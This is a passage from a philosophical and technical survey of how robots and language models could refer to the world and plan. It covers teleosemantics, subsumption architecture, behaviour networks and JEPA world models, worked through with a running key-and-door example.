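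Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for a state to refer from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state is about by what it is for. The state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long causal chain. It must also have a history of selection, by evolution, learning or training, in which it persisted because it carried that information. Cells in the visual cortex meet both conditions, since they carry information about edges and evolution favoured them for that. Smoke meets only the first, since it carries information about fire but was not selected for doing so. The history of selection also makes error possible. If training preserved a state in the robot because it was active when doors were locked, then its activity in front of an unlocked door is a mistake. Without that history, the same activity would not count as a mistake.

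They argue that some language models meet both conditions without having a body. People write about the world they live in, so text carries information about that world, and a model trained on text learns some of it secondhand. A person's connection to what they think about can also be long and indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it.

The required history of selection is harder to establish for language models. Whether a model predicts the next word correctly depends only on text. But developers usually train the model further on people's rankings of its answers, which are based partly on truthfulness, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this further training gives the internal states that help produce true answers the function of tracking facts. They suggest more tentatively that prediction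 alone may give states this function in restricted domains. For example, a network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game would benefit from internal states that track the position of the pieces, and researchers have found such states in these networks.

An internal state may match the structure of something in the world without being about it. Given a few examples that paired colour words with numerical colour codes, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could produce codes for colours not in the examples. This suggests that its encoding of colour words mirrors the relations among colours. But some mapping between two sets of things is nearly always available, so a match by itself does not show that one set is about the other.

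A robot body does not automatically help a language model refer to the world. In a 2026 post on the finished paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model gains no new power to refer if it only passes commands to a separate system that moves a robot. They see more promise in recent models trained jointly on images, language, and the robot's own posture and actions, because this training preserves states that help the robot bring about a result. They leave open which part of a complex agent would have the content, though a planning module is one candidate. They claim only that some of a machine's states are about things whether or not anybody interprets them, not that the machine understands anything, so their claim does not settle the philosopher's question about the robot.

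### Borrowed connections

In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad objects that computing with vectors is still manipulation of arbitrary symbols, and that second-hand grounding works only for someone who has enough first-hand grounding to build on. A blind person can learn a great deal about colour from what sighted people say, but understands what they say through direct experience of other things. A language model has no such experience to start from, so its words have meaning only for its users. This is a serious difference from the uranium case, since people who have never encountered uranium have handled other metals. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a language model's complete dependence on people's contact with the world is a substantial difference.

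Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. They diagram two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world: the person can consult and interpret what other people have written, or prompt a model and interpret its output. The diagram also has an arrow for people's direct experience of the world, which is absent from the model's route. They hold that even if a state in the model tracks something real, it does so by relying on connections that human writers made. The diagram states this position clearly but cannot prove it, because the two sides dispute whether a trained model has any connection to the world of its own.

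Floridi and colleagues extend the point to present-day robots, which they say process digital representations of sensor data and lack the experience that people have. This objection seems to apply to people too, since a human brain receives signals from the eye and never the door itself. They therefore need to explain why nerve impulses are better suited than pixels to being about the world. Their answer appeals to lived experience and accountability to other speakers, which bear more on what a state means for the robot than on whether its plans will work. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad endorses their verdict on language models but is more hopeful about robots. He thinks an autonomous robot would have a chance if it could recognise and handle the things its words refer to, on something like a human scale.

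Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, challenges the teleosemantic appeal to selection history. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals such as frogs. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so the surviving frogs have detectors that track flies. Raters, by contrast, select a language model for outputs they find acceptable, and any connection to the facts is the raters' own. If most raters shared a false belief about how a certain lock works, training would favour states that match the belief, and it would be unclear whether the function of those states was to track locks or opinions about locks.

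A robot that learns by trying doors is in a better position, because the door opens or stays shut whatever anyone believes. Cojocariu would probably still refuse to call its states grounded, since on this view living creatures achieve grounding through encounters that matter to them. A child, for example, has a connection to cats before learning the word "cat". But that requirement again concerns what things mean for the agent. The objection about borrowed selection is stronger, and it does not apply to the robot.

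The theory may also apply too widely. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, points out that engineers also tune a simple industrial controller until its internal states guide behaviour successfully. If that counts as selection, the controller's states may be about temperature or pressure. A defender of the theory can accept this, but then being about something requires little and is far from enough for planning.

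### Reference as a profile

All these arguments treat reference as a link between one state and one thing. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) thinks this picture is too simple even for people. Nobody can look inside another speaker to check that "Paris" is attached to the right city, but others can observe that the speaker distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas, draws suitable conclusions, accepts corrections and recognises the same city under another description. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile. Context affects which parts of the profile become active, so a question about capitals draws on different parts of the profile for Paris than a question about the Louvre.

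According to Rhee, human practice leaves traces of such profiles in text, and training turns them into stable numerical relations inside a model. The resulting reference would be derivative and would not amount to human understanding. Rhee says that this account is supported only indirectly by findings that some features inside networks respond to particular entities.

The idea suits planning fairly well. The robot has to recognise the door as the same one when it sees the other side on returning from room B, distinguish it from the cupboard door, and revise the door's status from locked to unlocked without losing track of which door it means. A single link between a token and an object explains little of this. But a profile learned from text concerns doors in general, or famous ones. To pick out this door in this building, the robot still needs its camera or somebody's description of where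 the door is. The profile also would not persuade a sceptic who already grants that the octopus can answer every question correctly.

### Thinking about a door that is not yet open

Planning is especially hard for any account of grounding to explain, because a robot that plans to open a door needs an internal state about the door being open before it opens.

The cognitive scientist Giovanni Pezzulo, who designed the simulated thief DiPRA, has proposed that planning reuses machinery for controlling movement. When an agent acts, an internal predictor receives a copy of the motor command and predicts what the senses should register next. The agent compares this prediction with the actual sensation, corrects its movement and improves the predictor. To plan, the agent runs the same predictor without moving. It treats the predicted sensation as the current one, selects another action and predicts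 again. The robot could rehearse turning the key, feeling the bolt slide, pushing the door and seeing room B without leaving the far wall.

Pezzulo and Cristiano Castelfranchi have called this the symbol detachment problem, which is how a state can be detached from the present situation and still be about the world. Pezzulo proposes that the predictor becomes connected to doors while the robot is acting, when what happens confirms or corrects each prediction, and that the connection persists when the robot runs the predictor offline. This fits the two conditions from teleosemantics, because the predictor's states carry information about what doors do and learning preserved them for that reason. The proposal also satisfies Taddeo and Floridi's condition fairly well, since the corrections come from the robot's own sensors and nobody has to label anything.

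A robot's prediction can therefore be about a door's opening before that opening has caused anything in the robot. Past openings shaped the predictor, and an earlier look at this door, kept in memory, determines which door the prediction is about. The prediction is still about that door even if it is false. Someone may have changed the lock, or errors may have built up over a long rehearsal, because each imagined step starts from the last one and nothing outside corrects it. It would be worse if the robot mistook the imagined opening for a real one and drove into the closed door. The same sensory pattern can serve as a perception, a forecast or a goal, so the robot also needs a way to distinguish these uses, which a good predictor does not provide by itself.

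The proposal works best for results that the robot could see or feel. It helps less when a plan depends on facts that have no particular appearance, such as that the package belongs to someone else or must arrive by Thursday. Harnad's zebra example suggests one way to extend the proposal, by combining grounded parts into a description of something the agent has never encountered. But this brings back the rule-governed combination of parts that made symbols attractive in the first place.

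## Planning with behaviours instead of descriptions

A robot with no internal descriptions of doors does not need to connect such descriptions to real doors. Rodney Brooks, of MIT, took roughly this approach in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) and several related papers. Brooks complained that AI researchers manipulated symbols they had rarely connected to anything physical. His own robots relied on their sensors instead, on the principle that "the world is its own best model". According to Jordanous (2020), Brooks also wanted to do without engineered environments, and used the evolution of human intelligence as a guide to what robots should master first.

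### Robots in layers

Brooks called the design a subsumption architecture. It is built from small circuits, each with a timer, that turn sensor readings into responses. The circuits send each other signals along wires but do not share their internal states. The designer gets one layer working as a complete behaviour before adding another. Circuits in the new layer can block or replace signals in the old one. No central program collects all the information and decides what the robot will do.

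The robot Allen had three control layers. The first stopped it from hitting things, the second made it wander, and the third sent it to explore distant places. Allen treated every sonar echo as a force pushing it away, so it could keep clear of a chair without classifying it as a chair. Brooks described behaviour like this as emerging from the robot's interactions with the world. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, objects that the designers had plainly built the behaviour in.

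In room A, Allen would wander, avoid the walls and ignore the key. A designer could add one layer that grips any key the robot meets, another that turns a key in a lock, and others that respond to open doorways and packages. The robot might then fetch the package, and an onlooker might think it had planned to. But the robot would not have compared any courses of action or predicted their results.

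Müller cites three criticisms from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. Robots of this type fail when they have to combine sensor readings over time in complicated ways. It is hard to give them a new task, and hard to understand them once many simple units interact. Commercial robots therefore rarely use the design throughout, though many have a reactive bottom layer.

### Kirsh on concepts

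Kirsh summarised the theory behind these robots as exchanging representation for control. For example, an insect that lives on sugar among slow but wily predators might feed, wander, run away or stop short, starting each activity when it detects a certain condition nearby. If the designer gets the priorities among these activities right, the insect runs away at one moment and feeds at another, as if it were choosing between goals, although it never predicts what either activity will achieve.

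The same principle covers some human tasks. In a jigsaw puzzle, the shapes and the picture may constrain each placement so tightly that someone who looks in the right places never has to try a piece and take it out again. Kirsh called such puzzles perceptually hard but intellectually simple. Fetching the package is different because the robot needs some connection between keys and doors that it cannot get from the scene. If room A also contained an umbrella, a cup and a box, the robot could not tell from looking at the closed door that the key would help and the umbrella wouldn't.

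Kirsh thought Brooks had described his own thesis badly. Brooks's robots are full of wires whose signals vary with edges and other features of their surroundings. If that were enough for representation, Brooks would be using representations everywhere. Kirsh thought Brooks was really arguing against concepts. A creature with a concept can recognise a property that several things share and consider whether something else might have it too. Unlike a signal from a bumper that has hit a closed door, a concept of being locked would let the robot think of this door, the cupboard and a suitcase it had never seen as locked, and think of the door as unlocked while it was still locked.

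Kirsh accepted that concepts might not require symbols, since a system might have all these abilities even if nobody could find separate pieces of notation inside it. He also argued that concepts are fast enough for everyday action, because a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds. This shows that thinking with concepts can be fast, but not that people use concepts when they walk or reach for a cup.

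### Plans as advice

Kirsh counted taking advice among the activities that rely on concepts but not on a detailed model of the world. Agre and Chapman, also at MIT, thought that following a plan is much like taking advice. In *What are plans for?* (1988), they compare a plan to instructions from another person. Whoever uses it has to work out what it means in the situation at hand, and may depart from it. The plan is only one of the things that help the agent repeatedly decide what to do next. They argue against the view that a plan is a program that a simple mechanism carries out step by step until something goes wrong.

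Some of Agre and Chapman's objections to plans as programs are familiar ones about long searches and changing worlds, but they add a useful point about luck. Someone walking to the kitchen to fetch a pen may find the kitchen door closed, or may notice a pen on a desk just outside. A planner can list the closed door as a condition to check, but it is much harder to list every stroke of luck that would make the rest of the plan unnecessary. Agre and Chapman also note that an instruction such as PUT-ON(A, B) assumes the robot can tell which objects are A and B, which is easy if everything has a bar code but harder with suitcases at an airport. They scorned systems that make a new plan only when the old one fails, comparing them to a driver who waits to hit something before changing direction.

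Their own program, Pengi, plays the video game Pengo, in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees. Pengi has a visual system, a simple motor system and a central system of combinational logic, a circuit whose output depends only on its present input. Pengi neither makes nor follows plans. Agre and Chapman call its internal states deictic because they pick things out by their relation to Pengi and to what Pengi is doing. Where a traditional program would give each bee a permanent name, such as BEE-34, Pengi has a state for the-bee-I-am-chasing, which picks out different bees at different times.

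A robot could use the-key-I-am-holding in the same way, without keeping a record of every key. But if the brass key opens the cellar and the steel key opens the attic, the robot has to tell them apart even when it is holding neither, and the-key-I-am-holding doesn't let it do that.

One of Agre and Chapman's examples requires looking ahead. No ice cube is in line with the bee, but the penguin can kick one cube to the right so that it stops against another, in line with the bee, and then walk round and kick the same cube again. A conventional planner would produce a four-step plan of two walks and two kicks. An improvising player decides each step afresh, and after the first kick the new position makes the second an obvious choice. The first kick is harder to explain, because its only use is to prepare for the second. Agre and Chapman label the other cube "the-stop-cube", which describes a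 role it will have only once the penguin has kicked the first cube at it. They also say that improvisation involves ideas about what might happen. Pengi is therefore much stronger evidence that an agent can do without stored plans than that it can do without anticipation.

In a reply to Matthew Ginsberg, Chapman recalled that several researchers had independently concluded in 1985 that activity does not need plans. Ginsberg had criticised "universal plans", which specify in advance what to do in every situation. He argued that such plans grow exponentially and cannot be built for realistic problems, and he extended the argument to Pengi. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 situations, and thirty allow more than a billion. Deictic states reduce the number of situations, since one response can serve for any bee, but they reduce it less when the differences between objects matter.

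The comparison with advice also explains little about where plans come from. A note reading "the key is by the far wall" will help the robot only if somebody has already worked out that it needs the key. Agre and Chapman were explaining how agents use plans, and had only begun to model this. They were watching how people playing cooperative video games used what they said to each other. They also held that "planning" should imply that there is a plan, so by their usage Pengi does not plan.

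### Representation or central control?

Müller argues that Brooks gave up central control, not representation. He applies the same standard to Brooks's robots and to the older symbolic programs. If a state represents whatever it depends on, then the circuits in Brooks's robot Allen represent obstacles. If a state has to mean something to the machine itself, then the number 20 in a symbolic program's memory doesn't represent anything either. The number looks like a representation because people can read it in a way they can't read the settings of Allen's circuits. Either way, Müller sees no difference in representation between the two. The older programs differed in having a central part that controlled the machine through models and plans.

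He is right that one standard should apply to both. But if a representation is an internal stand-in that guides action, the two still differ. Allen's sonar forces concern obstacles that are there now. While STRIPS is planning, its model can state that the door is unlocked when the door is still locked and the robot has not moved. A planner needs internal states like this, whether a central program holds them or they are spread over many small units.

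Müller was hopeful about machines without central control. He listed planning, memory and language among the things that seem hard for them, but noted that Brooks thought planning possible. He concluded that only conscious agents need a central controller, and that nobody had shown that intelligent action needs consciousness.

### The argument from representation-hungry tasks

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio (1994) had already objected that the showcase examples were too easy, because in each one the surroundings supply a signal that can replace an internal stand-in. A robot that avoids walls, for example, can sense the walls. No such signal is available for thinking about something absent, such as a package behind a closed door, or something abstract, such as the property that a padlock, a bolt and a password share.

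Clark and Toribio also considered whether they had conceded most of the debate to their opponents, since representations might be needed only in rare moments of reflection. They replied that people constantly consider what might have happened and group together things that look nothing alike.

Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin answered in 2014 that neither sort of thinking has to involve representations. According to Schlosser, they hold that picturing an absent thing may consist in re-enacting and recombining past perceptions. If perceiving is direct contact with the world and needs no representations, then re-enacting it needs none. They add that in abstract thinking, many different stimuli may well converge on one pattern in the brain, but this does not make the pattern a representation. Schlosser replies that people also think about absent things without picturing them, for example when they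 reason about what would follow if something were true. He also finds it unclear how anyone could re-enact direct contact with something that isn't there. These replies are reasonable, but his main argument does not depend on them.

He grants, for the sake of argument, that Degenaar and Myin are right on both counts, and argues that planning would still need representations. Thinking about next April happens now, but something has to connect the decision with what the person does in April. Schlosser goes through what opponents of representation could use to make the connection:

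- Affordances, the opportunities for action that an agent perceives directly, depend on the present surroundings, while a plan guides the agent through surroundings that change.
- Re-enactment would require the agent to repeat its original reasoning whenever it acted on the plan, which people plainly don't do.
- Habits do last, but people can plan things they have never done, such as taking a master's degree. Even if every single action in a plan is habitual, the arrangement may be new.
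- Skills learned from other people and then internalised have to become some kind of internal state. Schlosser thinks that this can only be a representation or a disposition to behave in a certain way.
- Dynamical systems theory describes an agent and its surroundings as one coupled system that tends to settle into certain patterns. The coupling changes too much between decision and action to preserve a plan, and a stable pattern inside the agent would again have to be a disposition or a representation.

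Schlosser concedes that a disposition can sometimes explain a decision about what to do later. Someone who decides that they will invite a friend to dinner when they see her at work may simply have acquired a disposition to speak when she appears. But he thinks a disposition cannot explain a decision to go somewhere with beautiful beaches in April, because that decision does not yet correspond to any particular action that the person could be disposed to perform.

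Intending to take a beach holiday in April might not require a representation of the holiday. The holidaymaker could instead acquire dispositions to notice advertisements for beaches, turn down invitations for April and compare prices on a free evening. A defender of representations can reply that this list has no natural end and that its items belong together only because they all concern the same holiday. That reply is convincing for people, but less so for a robot with forty behaviours, because an engineer could list every disposition that an intention gives it.

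Schlosser also treats dispositions and representations as competing explanations, but they may be compatible. A disposition satisfies his own definition of a representation if it depends on an internal state that stands in for the key and guides the robot to it. He also doesn't consider a system in which many dispositions are linked, so that one can create the conditions for another. Such a system could arrange familiar actions in a new order, which he says habits cannot explain.

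Schlosser also argues against the compromise that deliberate plans involve representations but skilled movement does not. Plans guide skilled movement, so if plans are representations, an explanation of the movement has to mention representations too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus tried to avoid this conclusion by proposing that plans merely trigger skills. Schlosser finds this implausible, because people also adjust a skill to their plans while exercising it. He is probably right about people. In a robot, however, an upper layer may send only an "on" signal to a wall-following circuit. The plan would then help explain why the robot is following the wall, but not how it stays 30 centimetres away from it.

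Schlosser's argument supports representation in general. He says explicitly that it implies nothing about symbols or a language of thought, so a map could be enough.

### A map made of behaviours

Maja Matarić, who worked in Brooks's laboratory, built a robot called Toto whose map was made of behaviours. Toto drove around an office building, following the walls with sonar and a compass. When its readings stayed the same for long enough, for example a wall on the right while it headed north, it recorded a landmark. Each landmark became a small, separate behaviour, which switched on when the sensor readings matched the landmark's description again. Toto linked each landmark to the ones it reached immediately before and after.

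A person sent Toto somewhere by selecting a landmark as the goal. That landmark sent a signal to its neighbours, which passed it on to theirs, and each added its own length to a running total. The landmark that matched Toto's current position received signals from one or more directions and turned the robot towards the shortest route. The process repeated at the next landmark. No part of the robot contained the whole route, and if Toto ended up in the wrong corridor, the landmark there had already received a signal it could use to direct the robot.

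Toto could therefore make trips that it had never made before, using links it had learned by driving around. Brooks acknowledged that it had representations. In a passage that Müller quotes, he said that Toto had "both a map, and a sense of where it is on the map". Toto's graph of landmarks stands in for the building and guides the robot to places it cannot yet sense. Toto is thus a good example of planning a route without a central planner or sentence-like descriptions, but it still plans with representations.

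Around 1990, Pattie Maes extended a similar idea from places to actions. Her agents had a module for each action they could take. Each module had an activation level, a number that measured its priority for controlling the agent. Activation spread backwards from the goals to modules that could achieve them, and from those to modules that could create the conditions they needed to run. The current situation also added activation, favouring modules that could run immediately. Modules reduced the activation of others that would undo their conditions. The agent ran a module when its conditions were met and its activation was high enough. In one example, a robot with two hands had to sand a board and spray-paint itself. By changing a few numbers, Maes could make an agent stick more closely to its goals or respond more readily to opportunities.

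### The key and the door, with behaviours

A much simplified network is enough for the robot to fetch the package. The goal, having the package in room A, has an activation of 1, and activation halves with each link back from the goal. At every moment, the robot runs the most active behaviour whose sensor test succeeds.

| Behaviour | Makes possible | Activation | Runs when the robot senses |
|---|---|---|---|
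| carry the package through the door | the goal | 1/2 | a package |
| go through the door | carrying the package | 1/4 | an open door |
| turn the key in the lock | going through the door | 1/8 | a key in its clip and a closed door |
| take the key | turning the key | 1/16 | a key on the floor |

At the start, the robot senses a closed door and a key on the floor. Three of the four tests fail, so it takes the key, although this behaviour has the lowest activation. Having the key in its clip lets the robot turn it, and the door opens. Going through the door has an activation of 1/4, which is higher than that of turning the key again. In room B the robot senses the package, and carrying it has the highest activation, 1/2. The robot brings the package back to room A, which meets the goal and stops the activation.

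This is the same sequence that STRIPS found, but the robot never stores it. The network also handles some surprises well. If a passer-by opens the door while the robot is on its way to the key, going through the door immediately becomes the most active behaviour that can run, and the robot stops heading for the key. If the key falls out of the clip, the robot senses a key on the floor and picks it up again. STRIPS needed PLANEX and a table of intermediate states to do something similar.

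Other surprises make it fail. If the package in room B is behind a cabinet, the robot comes in and senses an open door but no package, so it goes back to room A, where it senses an open door again. It will go back and forth until its battery runs out. Or suppose somebody locks the door while the robot is in room B. The robot senses the package, and because carrying it has an activation of 1/2 and turning the key only 1/8, it picks up the package and pushes it against the locked door.

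### Are the links preconditions under another name?

Both failures have obvious fixes. Going through the door should require that the robot is in room A, and carrying the package should require that the door is open. But these are the conditions IN(robot, roomA) and UNLOCKED(door) from the STRIPS table, which the network had left out. To work reliably, the network needs much the same information about what each action requires. Its links contain the rest of that information, since "turning the key makes going through the door possible" combines an effect of one operator with a precondition of another. Each module in Maes's networks was explicitly structured like a STRIPS operator, with a list of conditions, a list of things it was expected to make true and a list of things it was expected to make false.

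So the links serve the same function as preconditions and effects, and spreading activation backwards is a form of means-ends analysis. But the condition for going through the door is a sensor test, so no separate routine has to connect a token for the door to the door itself. The test for turning the key also works in either room, whereas the STRIPS operator required the robot to be in room A. With the repairs in place, the robot could therefore let itself out of room B, which the symbolic planner could not do with the operators as written. This advantage is small, because a programmer could rewrite the operator in a minute.

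A robot can also learn links by acting, as Toto did. If the robot has often been able to go through the door after turning the key, it can strengthen the link between the two behaviours without anyone writing an operator. In the network above, though, a person supplied every link, just as a person supplied the operators for STRIPS.

The network's simplicity becomes a disadvantage when there are many objects. STRIPS could use one operator, unlock(x, y), for any key and any door, with a statement for each key that fits. A network with a separate behaviour for every combination would need 100 of them for ten keys and ten doors. A single deictic behaviour for the-key-I-am-holding and the-door-in-front-of-me would avoid this, but it could not direct the robot to the brass key rather than the steel one before it had picked either up. Long chains are also a problem, because a behaviour twenty links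 from the goal has an activation of about one millionth, and a little noise could change how behaviours are ranked. Activation of this sort measures how directly a behaviour leads to the goal, but not the damage it might do on the way. Maes's inhibiting links help with direct conflicts, but they would not be much use in Sokoban, where the damage from a push may show only ten moves later.

### Wallis's intention without representation

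Peter Wallis made the most ambitious claim for this kind of planning in "Intention without representation" (*Philosophical Psychology*, 2004). He held that an agent can have full means-ends analysis and still avoid the symbol grounding problem, a much stronger claim than that simple reactions can look purposeful. The agent is supposed to work out which actions would achieve its goals, as GPS and STRIPS did, but by planning with its behaviours instead of descriptions of the world.

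The key-and-door network suggests why this could work. Someone could read the STRIPS tokens as being about folders and passwords, because nothing in the planner tied them to a door. The unit for turning the key is harder to reinterpret, because when the robot selects it, the robot moves its arm and uses its sensors to look for the lock. The results of actions might not need descriptions either. Instead of a token that means "the door is open", the network can have a link to the behaviour that an open door makes possible. Planning would then mean finding which behaviours make which others available, and each behaviour would already be connected to the world through the robot's body.

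Müller illustrates the difference with an example from Wallis. The Weather Rock hangs from a tree outside a club in Australia, and a sign explains that if the rock is wet, it is raining, and if it is swinging, it is windy. The rock is perfectly reliable, but somebody has to read the sign. A robot's sensor for open doors is no more sophisticated than the rock, but its signal goes directly to the circuits that drive the robot through the door, so the robot can use the information without anyone interpreting it.

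This is a good answer to the engineer's side of the grounding problem, but it is less clear whether it makes representation unnecessary. When activation passes through the unit for turning the key while the robot is still at the far wall, the unit stands in for an action that the robot may perform later. Newell and Simon would say that the unit designates that action, since the robot can use the unit to perform it. The link from this unit to the next can also be wrong, for instance if somebody has changed the lock. A behaviour network thus makes grounding easier, but it still has internal states that stand in for absent things. Wallis does not seem to have avoided such states in practice. Müller describes another of Wallis's projects, in which a robot vacuum cleaner built a grid map of its surroundings.

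Some goals are also hard to express as behaviours that become possible. If the robot has to keep the package dry, no new behaviour becomes available when it succeeds. The robot would need a moisture sensor and a way to tell in advance which routes lead through the rain.

Wallis's title mentions intention as well as planning. In a passage that Müller quotes, Wallis describes how the usual belief-desire-intention systems handle intention. Such a system chooses a recipe for action from a library, looking for one that could satisfy a goal. Once that recipe is active, the system "has an intention to achieve the relevant goal". Müller objects that this is only what people choose to call it, and that all that has happened is that something they call a plan has acquired a property they call being activated. The same objection would apply to a network of behaviours.

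A more practical difficulty, at least for the simple network described here, is that the more steps a plan has, the more easily something nearby can interrupt the first one. Taking the key has an activation of only 1/16, because it is four links from the goal. Suppose the robot has an equally important second goal, clearing away cups, which needs only one behaviour. Picking up a cup then has an activation of 1/2. If the robot sees a cup on its way to the key, it will turn aside to pick it up, and it will do the same for every other cup in the room.

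## Planning with learned models in vector form

The behaviour network that turned aside for every cup could not predict what situation an action would leave the robot in. A learned world model makes such predictions using a neural network that learns from recordings what tends to follow each action, so no programmer has to write operators for it. This fits Geib's remark that a black box could replace all the rules about results.

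### From a picture to an action

Many current systems use a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small and clear example. (This is Lucas Maes, not the Pattie Maes of the behaviour networks.) An encoder turns a camera picture o into a latent state z. A predictor takes a latent state and an action a, and computes the latent state that should follow. Its output has the same form as its input, so the program can feed the output back in, as in the rehearsals that Pezzulo proposed:

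z₀ = enc(o₀)

ẑ₁ = pred(z₀, a₁), ẑ₂ = pred(ẑ₁, a₂), and so on up to ẑₕ

A person specifies the goal with another picture, which the encoder turns into a vector g. The cost of a sequence of h actions is the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers:

C(a₁, …, aₕ) = ‖ẑₕ − g‖²

The planner searches for the action sequence with the lowest cost. It cannot try every sequence, because a motor command can take any value within a range. Most of these systems use the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random sequences, keeps the best few, draws the next batch near those, and repeats. The robot carries out only the first action, or the first few, then takes a new picture and searches again.

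Maes and colleagues trained both parts on recordings of pictures and actions, without rewards or task descriptions. Training reduces the difference between each predicted state and the state that the encoder computes from the next picture. On its own, this objective could be met perfectly by an encoder that gave every picture the same vector, which would make planning impossible. A second term therefore keeps the vectors spread out. Other systems avoid the problem by using an encoder that has already been trained on video and no longer changes.

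### The key and the door, with vectors

Suppose the encoder describes the robot's situation with four numbers: the robot's distance in metres from the far wall of room A, whether it has the key (0 or 1), whether the door is unlocked (0 or 1), and the package's distance from the same wall. A real encoder would not separate these facts so neatly. The key lies at the far wall, the door is at 4 metres and the package is at 6. The robot starts at 2 metres, so its state is (2, 0, 0, 6). The goal picture shows the robot and the package together in room A, with the key in the clip and the door unlocked, so the goal state is (3, 1, 1, 3).

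The robot has four actions. "Take" drives to the far wall and picks up the key, "unlock" drives to the door and tries the key, "go" drives towards the package until something stops the robot, and "carry" brings the package back to the 3-metre mark. The table gives the predicted state after each step of three candidate sequences, followed by its squared distance from the goal. The starting state has a squared distance of 12.

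| Sequence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go, go, go, go | (4, 0, 0, 6): 12 | (4, 0, 0, 6): 12 | (4, 0, 0, 6): 12 | (4, 0, 0, 6): 12 |
| take, go, go, go | (0, 1, 0, 6): 19 | (4, 1, 0, 6): 11 | (4, 1, 0, 6): 11 | (4, 1, 0, 6): 11 |
| take, unlock, go, carry | (0, 1, 0, 6): 19 | (4, 1, 1, 6): 10 | (6, 1, 1, 6): 18 | (3, 1, 1, 3): 0 |

A robot that scored only one step ahead would compare 12 for the door with 19 for the key, drive to the door and stay there. Taking the key would look like the worst first step because it puts the robot at the far wall, 3 metres from its position in the goal picture, while the door is only 1 metre from that position. The squares of these distances differ by 8, and having the key lowers the score by only 1. The trip also takes the robot further from the package. After four steps, however, the third sequence has by far the best score,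 so the robot starts with the key. If a passer-by unlocks the door in the meantime, the next picture gives the state (0, 1, 1, 6), and the search finds that "go, carry" is now enough.

The predictor contains the link between the key and the door. Given the action "unlock", it predicts an unlocked door if the state includes the key and a locked door otherwise. The precondition HOLDING(key) expresses the same dependency, but the network need not contain any such expression.

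Because its actions have names, the plan "take, unlock, go, carry" is itself a string of tokens, as a defender of symbols could point out. A robot arm's plan is usually a list of vectors that describe small movements. The cross-entropy method averages the best candidate plans, which a program cannot do with named actions such as "take" and "unlock".

Goals are harder to specify in this form. A STRIPS goal could specify only IN(package, roomA), while a picture also includes irrelevant details. If the photographer had locked the door again before taking the goal picture, a state with the package delivered but the door unlocked would still have a cost of 1, and the robot might go back to lock the door.

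### What the model has to predict

The term "world model" has become loose. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu notes that even a policy, which maps situations to actions, can be seen as containing a world model implicitly. Systems with a separate world model differ in what the model must predict.

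DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games using a model that was not given the rules. For each latent state, the model predicts the immediate reward, the value (how much reward to expect from there on) and the moves worth considering. The training does not require the latent state to resemble the board. A robot trained this way to deliver packages could ignore the colour of the walls, but its model might also leave out the positions of cups, and would then be little use for clearing them away.

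The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learn to predict future observations and rewards, then practise in the imagined situations. Maes and colleagues point out that such an agent acts directly from its policy after training. A Dreamer-style robot might therefore pick up the key without predicting anything at that moment. The lookahead took place during training, and the policy preserves its results. This is closer to a habit built in by an engineer than to planning on the spot, although the agent developed the habit through its own practice.

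A JEPA predicts only future latent states, so it does not have to generate every pixel, most of which do not matter to the plan. Meta's robot version of *V-JEPA 2* (2025) took 16 seconds to choose each action, while a planner built on the video generator Cosmos took four minutes, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the drawback is that nobody can read the predictions directly. A person can check a STRIPS plan line by line, but a V-JEPA 2 latent state is a grid of more than 360,000 numbers.

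### Robots that plan in latent space

V-JEPA 2 learned about actions from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Controlling robot arms in two laboratories that were not in those recordings, it picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. These results are weaker evidence of planning than they seem, because people had already done the means-ends reasoning for the pick-and-place tasks. They supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and a timetable for moving from one picture to the next. In the comparison with Cosmos, the model planned only one action ahead, which is too short a horizon for choosing a step that only helps later, such as picking up a key.

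*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) gave its robots only a picture of the final result, and included two simulated tasks in which moving straight towards the goal fails. In one, a kitchen appliance blocks the direct path to the target. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters typically left the arm stuck on the wrong side, like the robot at the locked door, while larger ones learned to go around. In the other, the arm has to push an object and return to where it started, so moving the arm does not by itself bring the scene closer to the goal picture. No model succeeded with less than about 10²² training operations, but all of them began to succeed beyond that. The test was lenient, since any movement of the object towards its target counted as success. Even so, these tasks are better evidence than V-JEPA 2's results that an agent without symbolic operators can make a plan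 whose first step looks unpromising.

Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, lifted objects in 50% of trials on a real arm but completed pick-and-place in only 27%. π0.5, a system that learns from demonstrations and takes instructions in words, succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials but none of the lifting trials. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was rare in π0.5's training data. The two systems differ in too many ways to compare fairly, but the results are consistent with a planner being able to use the same knowledge for goals that its training did not emphasise, an advantage that STRIPS also had.

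Other recent work improves the search or the latent states. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to make predictions and to propose actions, so the search has sensible candidates to evaluate. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) reduces planning time to about 11 milliseconds, fast enough for continuous control. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around objects and succeeds in 86.1% of trials with a robot arm, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1.

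| System | Task | Success | Planning time |
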